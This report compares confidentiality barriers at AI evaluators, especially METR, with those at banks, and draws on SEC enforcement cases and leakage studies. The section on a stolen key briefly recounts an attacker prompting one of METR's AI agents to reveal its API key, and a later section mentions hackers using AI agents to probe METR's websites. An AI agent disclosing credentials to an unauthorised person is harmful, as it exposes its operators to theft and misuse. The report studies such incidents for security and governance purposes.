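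Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the release of non-public information. A company that left would have kept its secrets out of the report, but METR's staff would still have remembered them. The procedure also doesn't remove the need for staff who see several companies' information. Someone at METR almost certainly had to compare what all four companies had disclosed to assess the whole industry.

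METR acknowledged that it mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that some interesting supporting details were left out without any note. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That protects secrets, since a ranking of unreleased models would be very useful to a competitor. But METR attributed choices like these partly to its need for good relationships with the companies, and readers couldn't find out which company was the least careful. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

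### The stolen key

In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR. An API key is a password that lets software send requests to a company's models. METR's August security update (2026) describes how the theft happened. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server was reachable from the internet but was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had built the server's app with heavy help from AI, and a flaw in the app silently switched the login off. For several days, anyone who found the server's address could use it.

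METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related words. The attacker then prompted one of the agents to reveal the key, and over the next three weeks used about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure isn't a direct financial loss, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out.

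METR's barrier worked in one respect. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, so the attacker couldn't use the key to reach them. If METR had given everyone the same access, the attacker might have spent three weeks using an unreleased model.

The three weeks it took to notice the theft are more worrying than the theft itself. METR's evaluations use enormous amounts of computing, and its staff were so used to strange error messages from developers' systems that they didn't recognise these as a sign of theft. The internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer was rejecting for exceeding its limits. There was also no bill to alert anyone, and METR couldn't cap spending on that kind of key. Real misuse is harder to spot because an evaluator's normal work looks a lot like it. The same problem could hide an employee who was copying far more transcripts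 than an assignment required.

METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the developer. It has since added spending alerts where it can and clarified its rules about putting METR's credentials or data on personal machines. The SOC 2 report would have done little to help a developer assess this risk, because Insight Assurance examined METR's production platform but not developers' sandboxes or non-production accounts.

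### The database that held the wrong data

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public websites.

Around the same time, METR made two mistakes of its own. Through its public website of selected test transcripts, it accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases. The tool was meant to return only public data, but because of a bug, a skilled visitor could also reach unpublished results. This would have been a fairly small problem if the database had held only material from non-sensitive models, as intended, but METR had accidentally put some sensitive model data in it too.

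An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything non-public. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, work out which transcripts mattered and download them without causing an error message. METR considers this highly unlikely, which seems right given these facts.

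After the warning, METR shut down nearly all its public services, including the faulty tool. A few days later it put the tool back online without noticing the bug. Luckily, the attackers didn't try it again. METR later increased its logging of database queries, so its earlier records may have been incomplete.

This was a failure of METR's information barrier even if no attacker read the transcripts, because METR had moved sensitive data to a place with looser rules. METR deliberately makes less sensitive material easy for its researchers to use, so the misplaced transcripts may have been open to colleagues who did not need them for their work. A researcher testing one company's model might have come across a competitor's transcripts while doing their own job. METR's account deals mainly with external attackers and does not rule this out. Financial regulators treat this kind of exposure as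 a failure in itself, as in the American case over the trading firm Virtu's database.

METR now runs its public websites on infrastructure separate from its internal systems, so a mistake on a public site shouldn't expose internal data. This separation would have prevented the exposure to outsiders, but it wouldn't have stopped someone from putting the transcripts in the wrong database.

### The OpenAI dismissals

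Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that they allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to METR or other outside safety groups. Any information in dispute would have gone from OpenAI to an evaluator, so this isn't a case of an evaluator leaking.

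OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for that investigation, so talking to METR was part of his job. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details of what he had said or when.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had been working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and the three researchers said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

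NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Jasmine Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. If her account is accurate, OpenAI failed to maintain an information barrier within the company.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

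The researchers consider these reasons a pretext. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that OpenAI punished conduct that had been normal a month earlier, and that colleagues no longer know what they may say to outsiders. The public statements don't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't publicly specified what it believes the researchers shared, and they can't easily prove they shared nothing improper. OpenAI did sign METR up for another assessment in November, which suggests it doesn't think METR is careless with its secrets.

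The dispute does expose a weakness in any evaluator's barrier. METR can label and restrict information that arrives through an agreed channel, but if a company's employee tells METR more than the company intended, METR's staff may not realise that the information needs special protection. The company also can't ask them to protect information it doesn't know they have. OpenAI's later list of approved contacts for Apollo's team reduces this risk.

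The letter also shows how freely people move between evaluators and developers. OpenAI alone had hired two people from outside evaluators onto its safety teams. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, which has since brought Apollo in to assess it. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. There is no evidence that any of them carried secrets from one employer to the next, but METR's codenames and access controls can't affect what a former employee remembers at a new job.

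### Suppliers that serve several AI companies

Companies that provide training data have faced the problem of competing customers for longer than most evaluators have. Scale AI, which organises people to label and write data for training models, worked for several leading developers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, joined Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board.

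Within days, Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using it. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, though it said it had begun before the deal. Scale's data could reveal what its customers were trying to teach their models. Google didn't wait for evidence of a leak, evidently because it didn't want to depend on a barrier inside a company that its competitor half-owned. An evaluator that sold a large stake to one developer would probably lose its other customers just as fast. Smaller stakes seem to worry customers less, since OpenAI chose Goodfire for its embedded programme after Anthropic had invested in Goodfire.

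Hackers stole data from Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group Lapsus$ got into Mercor through an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, software that Mercor used. The breach allegedly involved about 4 terabytes of data, including personal information about Mercor's recruits. Some AI developers were reconsidering their contracts with Mercor because it also handles their data.

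According to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised users used knowledge from the Mercor breach to get access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. If so, a weakness in one supplier's software exposed a second supplier, and then one of that supplier's customers. A breach at an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets could do the same kind of damage to several competitors at once. Good barriers between the evaluator's teams would help only if they also limited how much a thief could reach with one stolen login.

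### Has any evaluator passed on a competitor's secrets?

There appears to be no publicly known case of an AI evaluator giving one company's secrets to another. METR's incidents involved outside attackers, the OpenAI dispute concerns information going to an evaluator, and Scale AI and Mercor aren't evaluators.

This is some evidence that blatant leaks are rare. If an evaluator had given a developer a competitor's training records, there is a good chance someone would have noticed, and the injured company would have had a strong reason to cut the evaluator off. Evaluators know this, and METR, for example, would probably lose most of its access if it got a reputation for leaking. That gives it a much stronger motive to be careful than a contract alone would.

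But the record is too short to show much more. If evaluators had completed 20 comparable engagements, each with a 14 per cent chance of a leak, there would still be about a one-in-20 chance of seeing no leaks at all. If outsiders heard about only one leak in five, the same clean record would be just as likely with a true leak rate of 70 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the real rate is probably far lower, but the clean record can't establish that.

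Outsiders may well hear about fewer than one leak in five. METR took weeks to notice the theft of $600,000 worth of credits, even though it left plenty of traces. A suggestion like Maya's leaves almost none, and Company B would have no reason to ask where it came from. A company that discovered a leak might settle the matter privately to avoid drawing attention to the secret, and the evaluator would gladly agree. METR deserves credit for publishing its own incidents, but it did so in late August, months after they happened, and showed the post to several AI companies first.

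METR's log of slips and near misses would be much better evidence than the absence of a scandal. Several minor entries a month would suggest that staff report their mistakes, while an empty log might only mean that they don't. METR has described the log publicly but hasn't said how many entries it contains or how many involved a competitor's information.

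## How does an information barrier in a bank work, and how does it fail?

METR can choose how much to publish about its own mistakes. American banks have less choice because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets, inspects their information barriers and publishes an order when it punishes a failure. Its cases go back to the 1960s and show in some detail which parts of a barrier tend to fail.

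### Merrill Lynch and Douglas Aircraft

In 1966 the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch was preparing to sell new bonds for Douglas Aircraft. Douglas officials warned Merrill's underwriting group, which handled the sale, that earnings were about to get significantly worse. According to Institutional Investor's *A Crime Foretold*, an employee in the group passed the warning to a research executive in the office that served large investors. Merrill's policy at the time allowed this. The executive promised not to discuss it with anyone except two named colleagues.

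Time reported that the SEC staff accused Merrill of then tipping off 15 of its largest customers, who sold their Douglas shares just before the price plunged, while thousands of small investors knew nothing. According to the SEC, the sales took place within a few days in late June 1966. Merrill said it was innocent, but it settled in November 1968 and adopted a written policy restricting what its underwriters could tell the rest of the firm.

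Merrill's earlier arrangement relied on a promise, much like a non-disclosure agreement, and the news still reached the office where it was worth the most. The new policy was meant to keep such news out of that office, and other firms adopted similar policies.

### What the law requires and what it offers

Congress made barriers a legal duty in 1988, in response to a run of insider-trading scandals. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act (originally 15(f)) covers broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. It requires them to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies reasonably designed, given the nature of their business, to prevent misuse of material non-public information. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act places a similar duty on investment advisers, which include many fund managers.

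A firm can break these laws without leaking anything. Its policy may not suit its business, or it may have a good policy that nobody follows.

The duty is also narrow in that it covers only information that matters to investors. A bank that passed one client's manufacturing method to another client might breach its contract without breaching section 15(g). *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020), a guide by two bank compliance specialists and a lawyer, points out that banks also build barriers for clients who just want confidentiality. But nearly all the enforcement cases are about trading, so they are weaker evidence of how well barriers protect secrets that only a competitor would want.

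An information barrier can also help a bank defend itself against a charge of insider trading. A bank is legally one person, so a court might otherwise treat its traders as knowing whatever its bankers know. SEC Rule 10b5-1 gives a firm a defence if it can show that the individual who decided on the trade did not know the inside information, and that the firm had reasonable policies to stop people who make such decisions from trading on inside information. Rule 14e-3 contains a similar defence for tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. The defence is especially valuable there because Rule 14e-3 can forbid trading on inside information about an offer even if nobody breached a duty by passing it on.

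Banks have a strong commercial reason to want barriers. Without one, a bank advising on a merger might have to stop trading both companies' shares, and a large bank advises on many mergers at once.

But the defence protects organisations, and a person who knows the secret can't rely on that defence, however good the firm's policies are. The same logic would help METR if its Anthropic team knew something that its OpenAI team didn't, but it wouldn't help somebody who had worked on both teams.

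### The control room and the watch list

An invented merger shows how the parts of a barrier work together. A bank is advising Alder, a publicly traded brewer, on a secret plan to buy Birch, a smaller brewer, for 40 per cent more than Birch's current share price. Anyone who learns of the plan can make a quick profit by buying Birch shares before the announcement.

Alder's bankers must first tell the control room, a small compliance team that tracks the bank's inside information, about the takeover plan. If the control room considers the plan material, it adds Alder and Birch to the watch list, a confidential list of companies on which the bank has or expects to get inside information. Traders don't see this list, because the sudden appearance of a small brewer on it would suggest a takeover. They can keep trading Birch shares as usual while the control room checks the trades.

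Morgan Stanley's system was meant to work roughly this way, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2006), an order that settled charges against the bank. Each day an analyst reviewed trades that the bank, its employees and their relatives had made in watch-list companies. For a takeover target like Birch, the analyst would look for purchases of the shares, or of call options, which pay off if the price rises.

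The system failed because staff missed a data-entry step. After entering each watch-list company into one database, they had to enter its securities again in a separate computer, which produced the daily reports. For about 3,000 companies, they didn't enter some or all of the securities in the second computer. Birch could therefore have been on the watch list while nobody checked who was buying its shares.

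Morgan Stanley also stopped checking about 251,000 accounts belonging to employees and their relatives. The control room had been reading two reports on these accounts and dropped one because it mistakenly believed the other contained everything. Nobody noticed for nearly four years. The gap may have done less harm than it seems, because about 73,000 accounts were inactive and the remaining report generally covered the staff most likely to have inside information.

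The SEC found that Morgan Stanley might have failed to detect trading on secret information. It didn't show that anyone had made such trades, and it didn't need to. The bank agreed to pay $10 million and hire an independent consultant (SEC, 2006). It also had to review four years of trades that it should have checked.

The control room knew of no cases of insider trading since 1997, but there were many accounts it didn't monitor, so it could have missed some. The clean record of AI evaluators has the same weakness.

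A watch list also depends on people reporting secrets to the control room and on the control room judging them correctly. Morgan Stanley had no adequate way to check that bankers had reported every important deal. A single analyst could decide that a deal wasn't material, and the bank didn't necessarily keep a record of the decision.

A 2012 report by the SEC's staff on barriers at 19 broker-dealers, including six of the largest, found similar problems. Proskauer's *Broker-Dealer Concepts* (2012), a law firm's summary, explains that some firms didn't put a company on a list until a client formally hired them. By then, Alder's bankers might have known about the plan for weeks. Other firms took a company off the list as soon as the deal became public, even though their bankers were still working on it and learning more.

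A barrier can also fail because it defines the protected information too narrowly. Deutsche Bank barred its research analysts from sharing "research in process" with customers, but its definition covered research only after an analyst had decided to publish and developed a thesis. Analysts could therefore discuss an idea with favoured customers while still drafting a report on it. Barrack and colleagues report that Deutsche Bank paid $9 million in 2016. METR's six confidentiality levels could fail in the same way if an evaluator thought a half-formed impression of a model was too vague to label.

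### The restricted list

Once the deal is public, or has become too risky to handle quietly, the control room moves Birch to the restricted list, which staff across the bank can see. The bank then largely stops trading Birch shares for itself and publishing research on the company, and employees can't trade the shares either. When this happened at Morgan Stanley, the control room typically reviewed the previous two weeks of trading.

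Many employees also have to ask permission before making any personal trade. The SEC's staff found in 2012 that most firms checked employees' trades against the permissions given, but many were less good at dealing with people who repeatedly failed to ask. Some firms reversed any trade made without permission, even one they would have approved. The staff thought this might be an effective deterrent.

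A restricted list only helps if it covers the right securities. In August 2024 the investment adviser Sound Point agreed to pay $1.8 million over its trading in collateralised loan obligations, which are bundles of company loans that investors buy in slices. Sound Point had sold slices of a bundle while it held inside information about a company whose loans were in it. The SEC found the firm's procedures inadequate for judging whether inside information about one borrower mattered to the value of the whole bundle.

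A month later Marathon Asset Management agreed to pay $1.5 million. Marathon invested in companies in financial trouble and joined groups of creditors that negotiated with them. The SEC said Marathon's procedures didn't deal properly with inside information that the groups' advisers might hold. The SEC didn't charge Marathon or Sound Point with insider trading.

This risk was publicly known before the Marathon case. In announcing its staff report, the SEC (2012) listed bankruptcy committees among the sources of secrets that some firms' controls missed. Firms had built their barriers around investment banking, where secrets come with a named client and deal, and paid less attention to secrets from other sources. An evaluator that labels everything it receives through its official access to a model may likewise overlook what one of its researchers hears at a conference.

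### Wall-crossing

Alder's bankers may need help from somebody outside the barrier, such as a research analyst who has followed the brewing industry for 15 years. They can tell the analyst about the deal through an approved and recorded step called wall-crossing. The control room first approves the request, and a supervisor may contact the analyst. The analyst accepts restrictions, which typically prohibit publishing on Birch or discussing it with clients until the deal is public or abandoned.

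Banks can't avoid wall-crossing, because some work needs knowledge from both sides. The danger is that these conversations become routine and stop going through the control room. The 2012 report found a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between people who had inside information and people who might profit from it. Firms thought there were too many of these conversations to record, so they relied on general warnings and on staff to report themselves.

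From 2006 to 2011, Goldman Sachs held such conversations in weekly "huddles", where its research analysts met traders to discuss their best short-term trading ideas. The confidential information in this case was Goldman's own, since a large bank's decision to upgrade a share can move its price. From 2007, analysts also passed ideas from the huddles to about 180 favoured hedge funds and investment managers, and the analysts' contributions could affect their pay, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman Sachs to pay $22M to settle analyst huddle claims*.

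Goldman had a rule against previewing rating changes but enforced it poorly. Compliance staff attended only some of the huddles. Barrack and colleagues add that Goldman's surveillance system ignored suspicious trades that made less than $650,000. In April 2008, an analyst drafted a report upgrading a company, highlighted the company at a huddle and recommended the upgrade later the same day. Goldman published the upgrade four days later. The SEC found hundreds of cases in which an analyst changed a rating within five business days of discussing the share at a huddle.

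Barrack and colleagues read this as proof that analysts did reveal coming changes. When the SEC (2012) announced the settlement, it described only a serious risk that they could. The timing of the rating changes makes some leaks very likely, though analysts naturally talk about shares they are already reconsidering. The SEC didn't have to establish whether analysts had leaked anything, because inadequate procedures were enough for a violation. Goldman paid $22 million, half of it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator.

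Mizuho's failure was simpler. One of its trading desks handled share buybacks for corporate customers, and each morning it told another desk on the same floor which buybacks were coming, although the second desk was rarely involved. Traders on the second desk then told other customers. Mizuho cut off that desk's access only after learning of the SEC's investigation, and it paid $1.25 million in 2018.

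At Morgan Stanley, employees on the private side of the barrier leaked information on purpose. The SEC (2024) found that from 2018 to 2021 Pawan Passi, who ran a desk there, and a subordinate told selected investors about upcoming block trades, which are private sales of very large numbers of shares. Morgan Stanley had assured the sellers, at their request, that it would keep the sales confidential. The investors bet against the shares before the sale and then used shares from the block to close out their bets. Because they were ready buyers, Morgan Stanley took less risk when it bought a block.

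The bank also failed to enforce the barrier between Passi's desk and a trading division on the public side, so it couldn't properly check whether that division had traded on the desk's information. Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million, and Finextra's *SEC charges Morgan Stanley and former exec with fraud* reports that the bank admitted making false statements about the trades. Passi paid $250,000 and accepted restrictions on working in the industry.

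Any control room would have found these leaks hard to stop, because Passi was entitled to the information and the leaks earned money for the bank. A nonprofit evaluator has less to gain from leaking because it doesn't trade against its clients, but giving one AI company a useful hint might help the evaluator win the next invitation.

### Walls, doors and databases

Banks usually put the bankers who work on mergers in a separate area with key-card access and restrict their electronic files to named team members. The SEC's staff found that some of these areas had glass walls, so passers-by could read documents or screens. Some IT and operations staff who supported the bankers had no physical barrier around them. In some places, Morgan Stanley's bankers and retail brokers worked in the same building and shared a cafeteria.

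The better electronic systems automatically limited a deal's files to its approved team, blocked logins from home and stopped people copying files to portable drives. Some firms also turned off autocomplete for email addresses, so that bankers would be less likely to send deal information to the wrong person. METR's siloed channels and separate copies of code resemble these controls fairly closely.

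Restricting access to files doesn't protect information that the firm itself broadcasts. Merrill Lynch announced large customer orders to its traders through loudspeakers called squawk boxes. The SEC found that from 2002 to 2004, retail brokers in three branches put their telephones next to the boxes and let outside day traders listen, often for the whole day. The day traders traded ahead of the customers and, according to Barrack and colleagues, paid the brokers kickbacks. Merrill had rules against this conduct but no written policy on who could have a squawk box, and it paid $7 million in 2009.

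Merrill's own traders heard about customers' orders too. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch to pay $10 million to settle SEC case* (2011) describes one who copied a client's trade and wrote in an instant message that he liked to do "what the smart guys are doing". The settlement also covered charges that Merrill had overcharged clients.

The Virtu case most resembles METR's misplaced transcripts. Virtu Americas carried out trades for large investors and also traded for itself, so its own traders weren't supposed to see customers' trades. The SEC alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 employees could look up those trades with a generic user name and password that many of them knew and shared, according to a Reuters report carried by KELO-FM. The amended complaint, quoted by the law firm Constantine Cannon, alleged that "virtually all employees" of Virtu Americas and a related broker-dealer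 had access. They could see each customer's name, what it had bought or sold, and the price and quantity. Large investors often spread an order over several days, so their recent trades can be a good guide to what they will trade next.

According to Sidley Austin's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023), Virtu responded that the data was only "hypothetically accessible" to more people than it intended. It said the problem arose while it was moving a newly acquired business onto its database, and that it reported the problem itself during a routine SEC examination. This is a reasonable defence of Virtu's honesty, but it doesn't show that the barrier worked. Investment Executive reports that the SEC alleged Virtu hadn't tracked who looked at the data, so nobody can now establish whether its traders used it.

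The SEC sued Virtu in September 2023, and the case ended in December 2025. Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted an injunction under section 15(g), without admitting the allegations. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), the regulator dropped its other claims, including the charge that Virtu had misled customers about its barriers and all claims against the parent company. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) concluded that weak controls can lead to enforcement even without evidence of misuse.

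METR's query logs may have had a similar gap. A missing log makes it impossible to prove misuse and equally impossible to prove innocence.

### Surveillance

If the rest of the barrier fails and somebody buys Birch shares the day before the announcement, surveillance may still catch them. Compliance staff compare trades with the bank's lists and look back for suspicious purchases after a deal becomes public. The better systems flag warning signs, such as a purchase from a new account or from one that has never traded a brewer's shares before.

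Wells Fargo's compliance staff failed to detect insider trading by one of the bank's brokers, despite having evidence of it. The broker had learned from a customer that a private equity firm planned to buy Burger King. He bought shares, made $175,000 and tipped off other people. After the announcement, compliance staff saw that he had traded within the previous ten days and worked in the city where Burger King was based. They also saw that he, many of his customers and the buyers were all Brazilian, but they closed the review without asking further questions.

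Barrack and colleagues doubt that any barrier could have kept this secret from the broker, because it came from a customer, not a colleague. Surveillance was the only part of the system with a real chance of working. But Wells Fargo's reviews were up to ten months behind, and its compliance staff kept no record of reviews that found nothing, so the bank couldn't show it had done them. Wells Fargo paid $5 million in 2014.

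Surveillance is also the part of a bank's information barrier that evaluators would find hardest to copy. Misuse of information in a bank usually ends in a trade, which is recorded with a time, a price and a name. An AI company that benefits from a competitor's secret trains a better model, and it will have many legitimate reasons for every change it made.

### Staff above the barrier

Somebody senior usually has to see both sides of the barrier. If Alder needs to borrow $3 billion to buy Birch, the executives who decide whether to lend it may include people who also oversee trading. Banks call these people "above the wall".

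The SEC's staff found that at some firms these executives received inside information without any record, restriction or monitoring. It is odd to relax the rules for them, since an executive who runs a trading business can influence far more trades than a junior analyst can. The staff was also concerned that some firms didn't systematically review employees' transfers from the private side to the public side. Maya's move from Company A to Company B was a transfer of this kind.

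In 2016 Ares Management, an investment firm, invested several hundred million dollars in a public company and placed a senior employee on its board. The same employee continued to take part in Ares's decisions about trading the company's shares. According to the SEC's *Private Equity Firm Ares Management LLC Charged With Compliance Failures* (2020), Ares learned about changes in the company's management, debt and hedging, partly through him. Ares then bought more than a million of the company's shares, 17 per cent of those available to the public.

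Ares put the company on its restricted list, and its compliance staff approved the purchases in advance. The SEC objected that the staff hadn't asked or recorded enough about what the board member and his team knew. Ares paid $1 million without admitting the findings, and the SEC didn't accuse it of insider trading.

Debevoise's *SEC to Fund Managers with Access to MNPI* (2020) criticizes the order for not specifying what further steps Ares should have taken, or explaining why the investment team, who presumably knew the company best, couldn't judge whether their own information was material. The first criticism is fair, because a firm can't easily follow a standard that it learns about only by being punished. The second is weaker, because the investment team also wanted to buy the shares, and letting them make that judgment defeats the purpose of having somebody else check.

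METR's staff who compared four companies for the Frontier Risk Report were in a similar position to the executives above the wall. Banks' experience suggests that such people need closer supervision than everyone else but often get less.

### Which failures the SEC punishes

| Case | What failed | Did the SEC find a leak or misuse? | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 2006 | Watch list and surveillance | No | $10 million |
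| Merrill Lynch, 2009 | Access to broadcast orders | Yes, brokers sold access | $7 million |
| Merrill Lynch, 2011 | Separation of client orders from the firm's own traders | Yes, traders copied clients | $10 million, including other charges |
| Goldman Sachs, 2012 | Contact between analysts, traders and clients | A serious risk of leaks | $22 million |
| Wells Fargo, 2014 | Surveillance | Yes, a broker traded | $5 million |
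| Deutsche Bank, 2016 | Definitions and monitoring of research | Yes, analysts told selected customers | $9 million |
| Mizuho, 2018 | Separation of two desks | Yes, traders told other customers | $1.25 million |
| Ares, 2020 | Checks on a person with two roles | No | $1 million |
| Morgan Stanley, 2024 | Confidentiality of block trades | Yes, as part of a fraud | More than $249 million |
| Sound Point, 2024 | Checks on bundled loans | No insider-trading charge | $1.8 million |
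| Marathon, 2024 | Handling of creditor groups' information | No insider-trading charge | $1.5 million |
| Virtu, filed 2023, ended 2025 | Access to a trade database | No | $2.5 million |

In about half of these cases, the SEC punished a firm without showing that anyone had misused a secret. That makes sense because leaks are hard to prove, and a regulator that waited for proof would usually act too late. Outside the block-trade fraud, the size of the payment also had little to do with whether information leaked. Mizuho's traders told customers about other customers' orders, yet Mizuho paid far less than Morgan Stanley did in 2006 for merely failing to check accounts.

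The list can't show how often barriers fail, because it contains only the failures that were discovered, several of them by luck. The SEC was looking into one watch-list company when Morgan Stanley discovered the other 3,000. Barrack and colleagues consider Wells Fargo unlucky, since the SEC probably wouldn't have looked closely at its controls if a broker hadn't committed a crime. The 2012 examinations are better evidence of how common weaknesses are, because inspectors went to 19 firms whether or not anything had gone wrong. They found gaps in oversight at most of them. Researchers have also tried to use trading data to measure leakage.

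Under the securities laws, broker-dealers and investment advisers must have a barrier, let inspectors examine it and answer for its weaknesses even when nothing has leaked. An AI evaluator is neither, so the SEC couldn't penalise METR under these sections for putting sensitive transcripts in the wrong database. METR's auditor examined only the design of its controls, and many of Morgan Stanley's worst failures in 2006 were in controls it had designed but didn't carry out.

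### Active policing or a cost of business

The settlements were small relative to the size of the firms that paid them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs Settles Over ‘Huddle’ Charges by SEC & FINRA (GS)* (2012) remarked that $22 million was not that much for Goldman. It was about seven hours of the firm's 2011 revenue, which was $28.8 billion. Morgan Stanley paid $10 million in 2006, less than $200 for each of its more than 53,000 employees. Ares managed over $100 billion, according to the compliance consultancy Vigilant (2020), but that figure overstates what Ares could have paid because most of the money belonged to its investors. Virtu paid $2.5 million. It handled about a quarter of the market orders that individual US investors placed, according to the SEC's complaint, which NYU Law quotes.

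A bank could easily treat penalties of this size as a cost of business. Ten compliance officers at $250,000 a year each would cost $10 million over four years, the same amount as Morgan Stanley's 2006 penalty. A bank that went without them and paid that penalty would have broken even, and if it was never caught, it would have saved the full $10 million.

Even the block-trade settlement may not have been large enough to deter a bank that thought only about money. Morgan Stanley gave up about $138 million, plus interest, and paid an $83 million penalty. Leaving the interest aside, a bank that expected those terms would still profit on average unless its chance of getting caught exceeded about 62 per cent. This calculation ignores legal fees, the parallel criminal case and the clients who might leave. It also ignores Passi's career, and the threat of losing a career may deter individuals better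 than a fine on their employer does.

Some banks also appear in more than one case. Goldman had already paid a $5 million penalty in 2003, in a case that included a violation of the same section, because its procedures didn't deal specifically with inside information from outside consultants. Morgan Stanley had cases in 2006 and 2024, and Merrill Lynch in 1968, 2009 and 2011. These repeat cases are weaker evidence against the banks than they seem, because the firms are enormous, have many separate businesses and are inspected often. Morgan Stanley's two cases were nearly 18 years apart and involved quite different failures.

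The counterargument is that the settlements show a regulator finding weak barriers and making firms repair them, often before anyone can prove harm. Morgan Stanley had to adopt its consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives, and report any improper trades its review uncovered. Goldman had to review all its procedures. This work can cost a firm more than the penalty, and it leaves the firm with a better barrier.

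Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. The SEC's staff first reviewed broker-dealers' barriers in 1990 and criticised their training, their records of wall-crossings and compliance staff's limited say over the watch list. In 2012 the staff generally found that the firms they examined had dealt with those concerns. The new weaknesses were mostly in areas where the business had changed or where firms still relied on informal habits, and Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough* reports that the staff planned to review those areas again.

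The fines alone are probably too small to explain that improvement. Inspections are a more likely cause, because a bank that expects examiners to ask for its wall-crossing records has a reason to keep them. Virtu itself reported its database problem during a routine examination, and might well have said nothing without one.

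## How much information crosses barriers in banks?

An inspector can check whether a bank records its wall-crossings but can't measure how much information crosses without a record. Economists have tried to estimate this from trading data. If a bank's traders keep buying a company's shares shortly before good news that the bank's loan officers probably knew about, the news may be reaching the traders.

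### How to detect a leak that nobody saw

If traders at Alder's bank buy shares in Birch a week before the takeover announcement, they will probably make money. Newswise's *Protecting confidential information within a bank may not be compatible with profit* reports that a target's share price rises by 20 per cent on average on the day of the announcement. But the purchase by itself is weak evidence that information crossed the barrier. The traders may have been lucky, heard a widespread market rumour, or known the brewing industry well enough to expect a takeover.

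Researchers therefore collect many cases. They compare a bank's trades in companies whose secrets it holds with its trades in other companies, and with trades in the same companies by banks that don't hold the secrets. Luck should even out over a large sample, and a rumour should help every bank about equally.

Expertise is much harder to rule out. A bank that lends to many brewers employs people who understand brewing, so it may trade brewers' shares well without anyone breaking a rule. It also chooses its borrowers and presumably prefers companies with good prospects, so an investor who copied its choices might beat the market. The best studies look for cases where expertise and a leak would produce different results. For example, a bank's expertise should outlast a loan, but the borrower stops sending confidential reports when the loan ends.

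Even a well-designed study will miss some leaks. A trader who hears good news and keeps the shares they already own makes no suspicious trade, and some secrets reach people who never use them. These studies therefore estimate how often traders seem to profit from secrets, which is presumably less often than secrets cross the barrier.

*Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (Tuch, 2014) proposes that regulators use this kind of analysis to rule out skill and coincidence when a bank's trading returns look abnormal. The analysis is less useful for securing convictions. *Insider trading has been rife on Wall Street, academics conclude* (The Economist, 2018) warns that the numbers may confuse a jury unless prosecutors can add vivid details, such as code words or suitcases of cash.

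### Studies that found signs of leakage

Mutual funds often belong to the same financial group as a bank. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, studied what such funds did after their bank lent to a company. The funds increased their stakes in the borrower far more than unaffiliated funds did. They also tended to buy borrowers whose shares later did well and sell those whose shares later did badly. Loyalty to the bank's clients could explain the larger increases, but it wouldn't explain this pattern of trading.

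The effect came largely from funds close to the lending bank, and mostly from young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman infer that the information travelled through informal channels such as personal acquaintance. If they are right, restricting access to files would have done little to stop it, and would do little to stop information passing between evaluators who share an office and eat lunch together.

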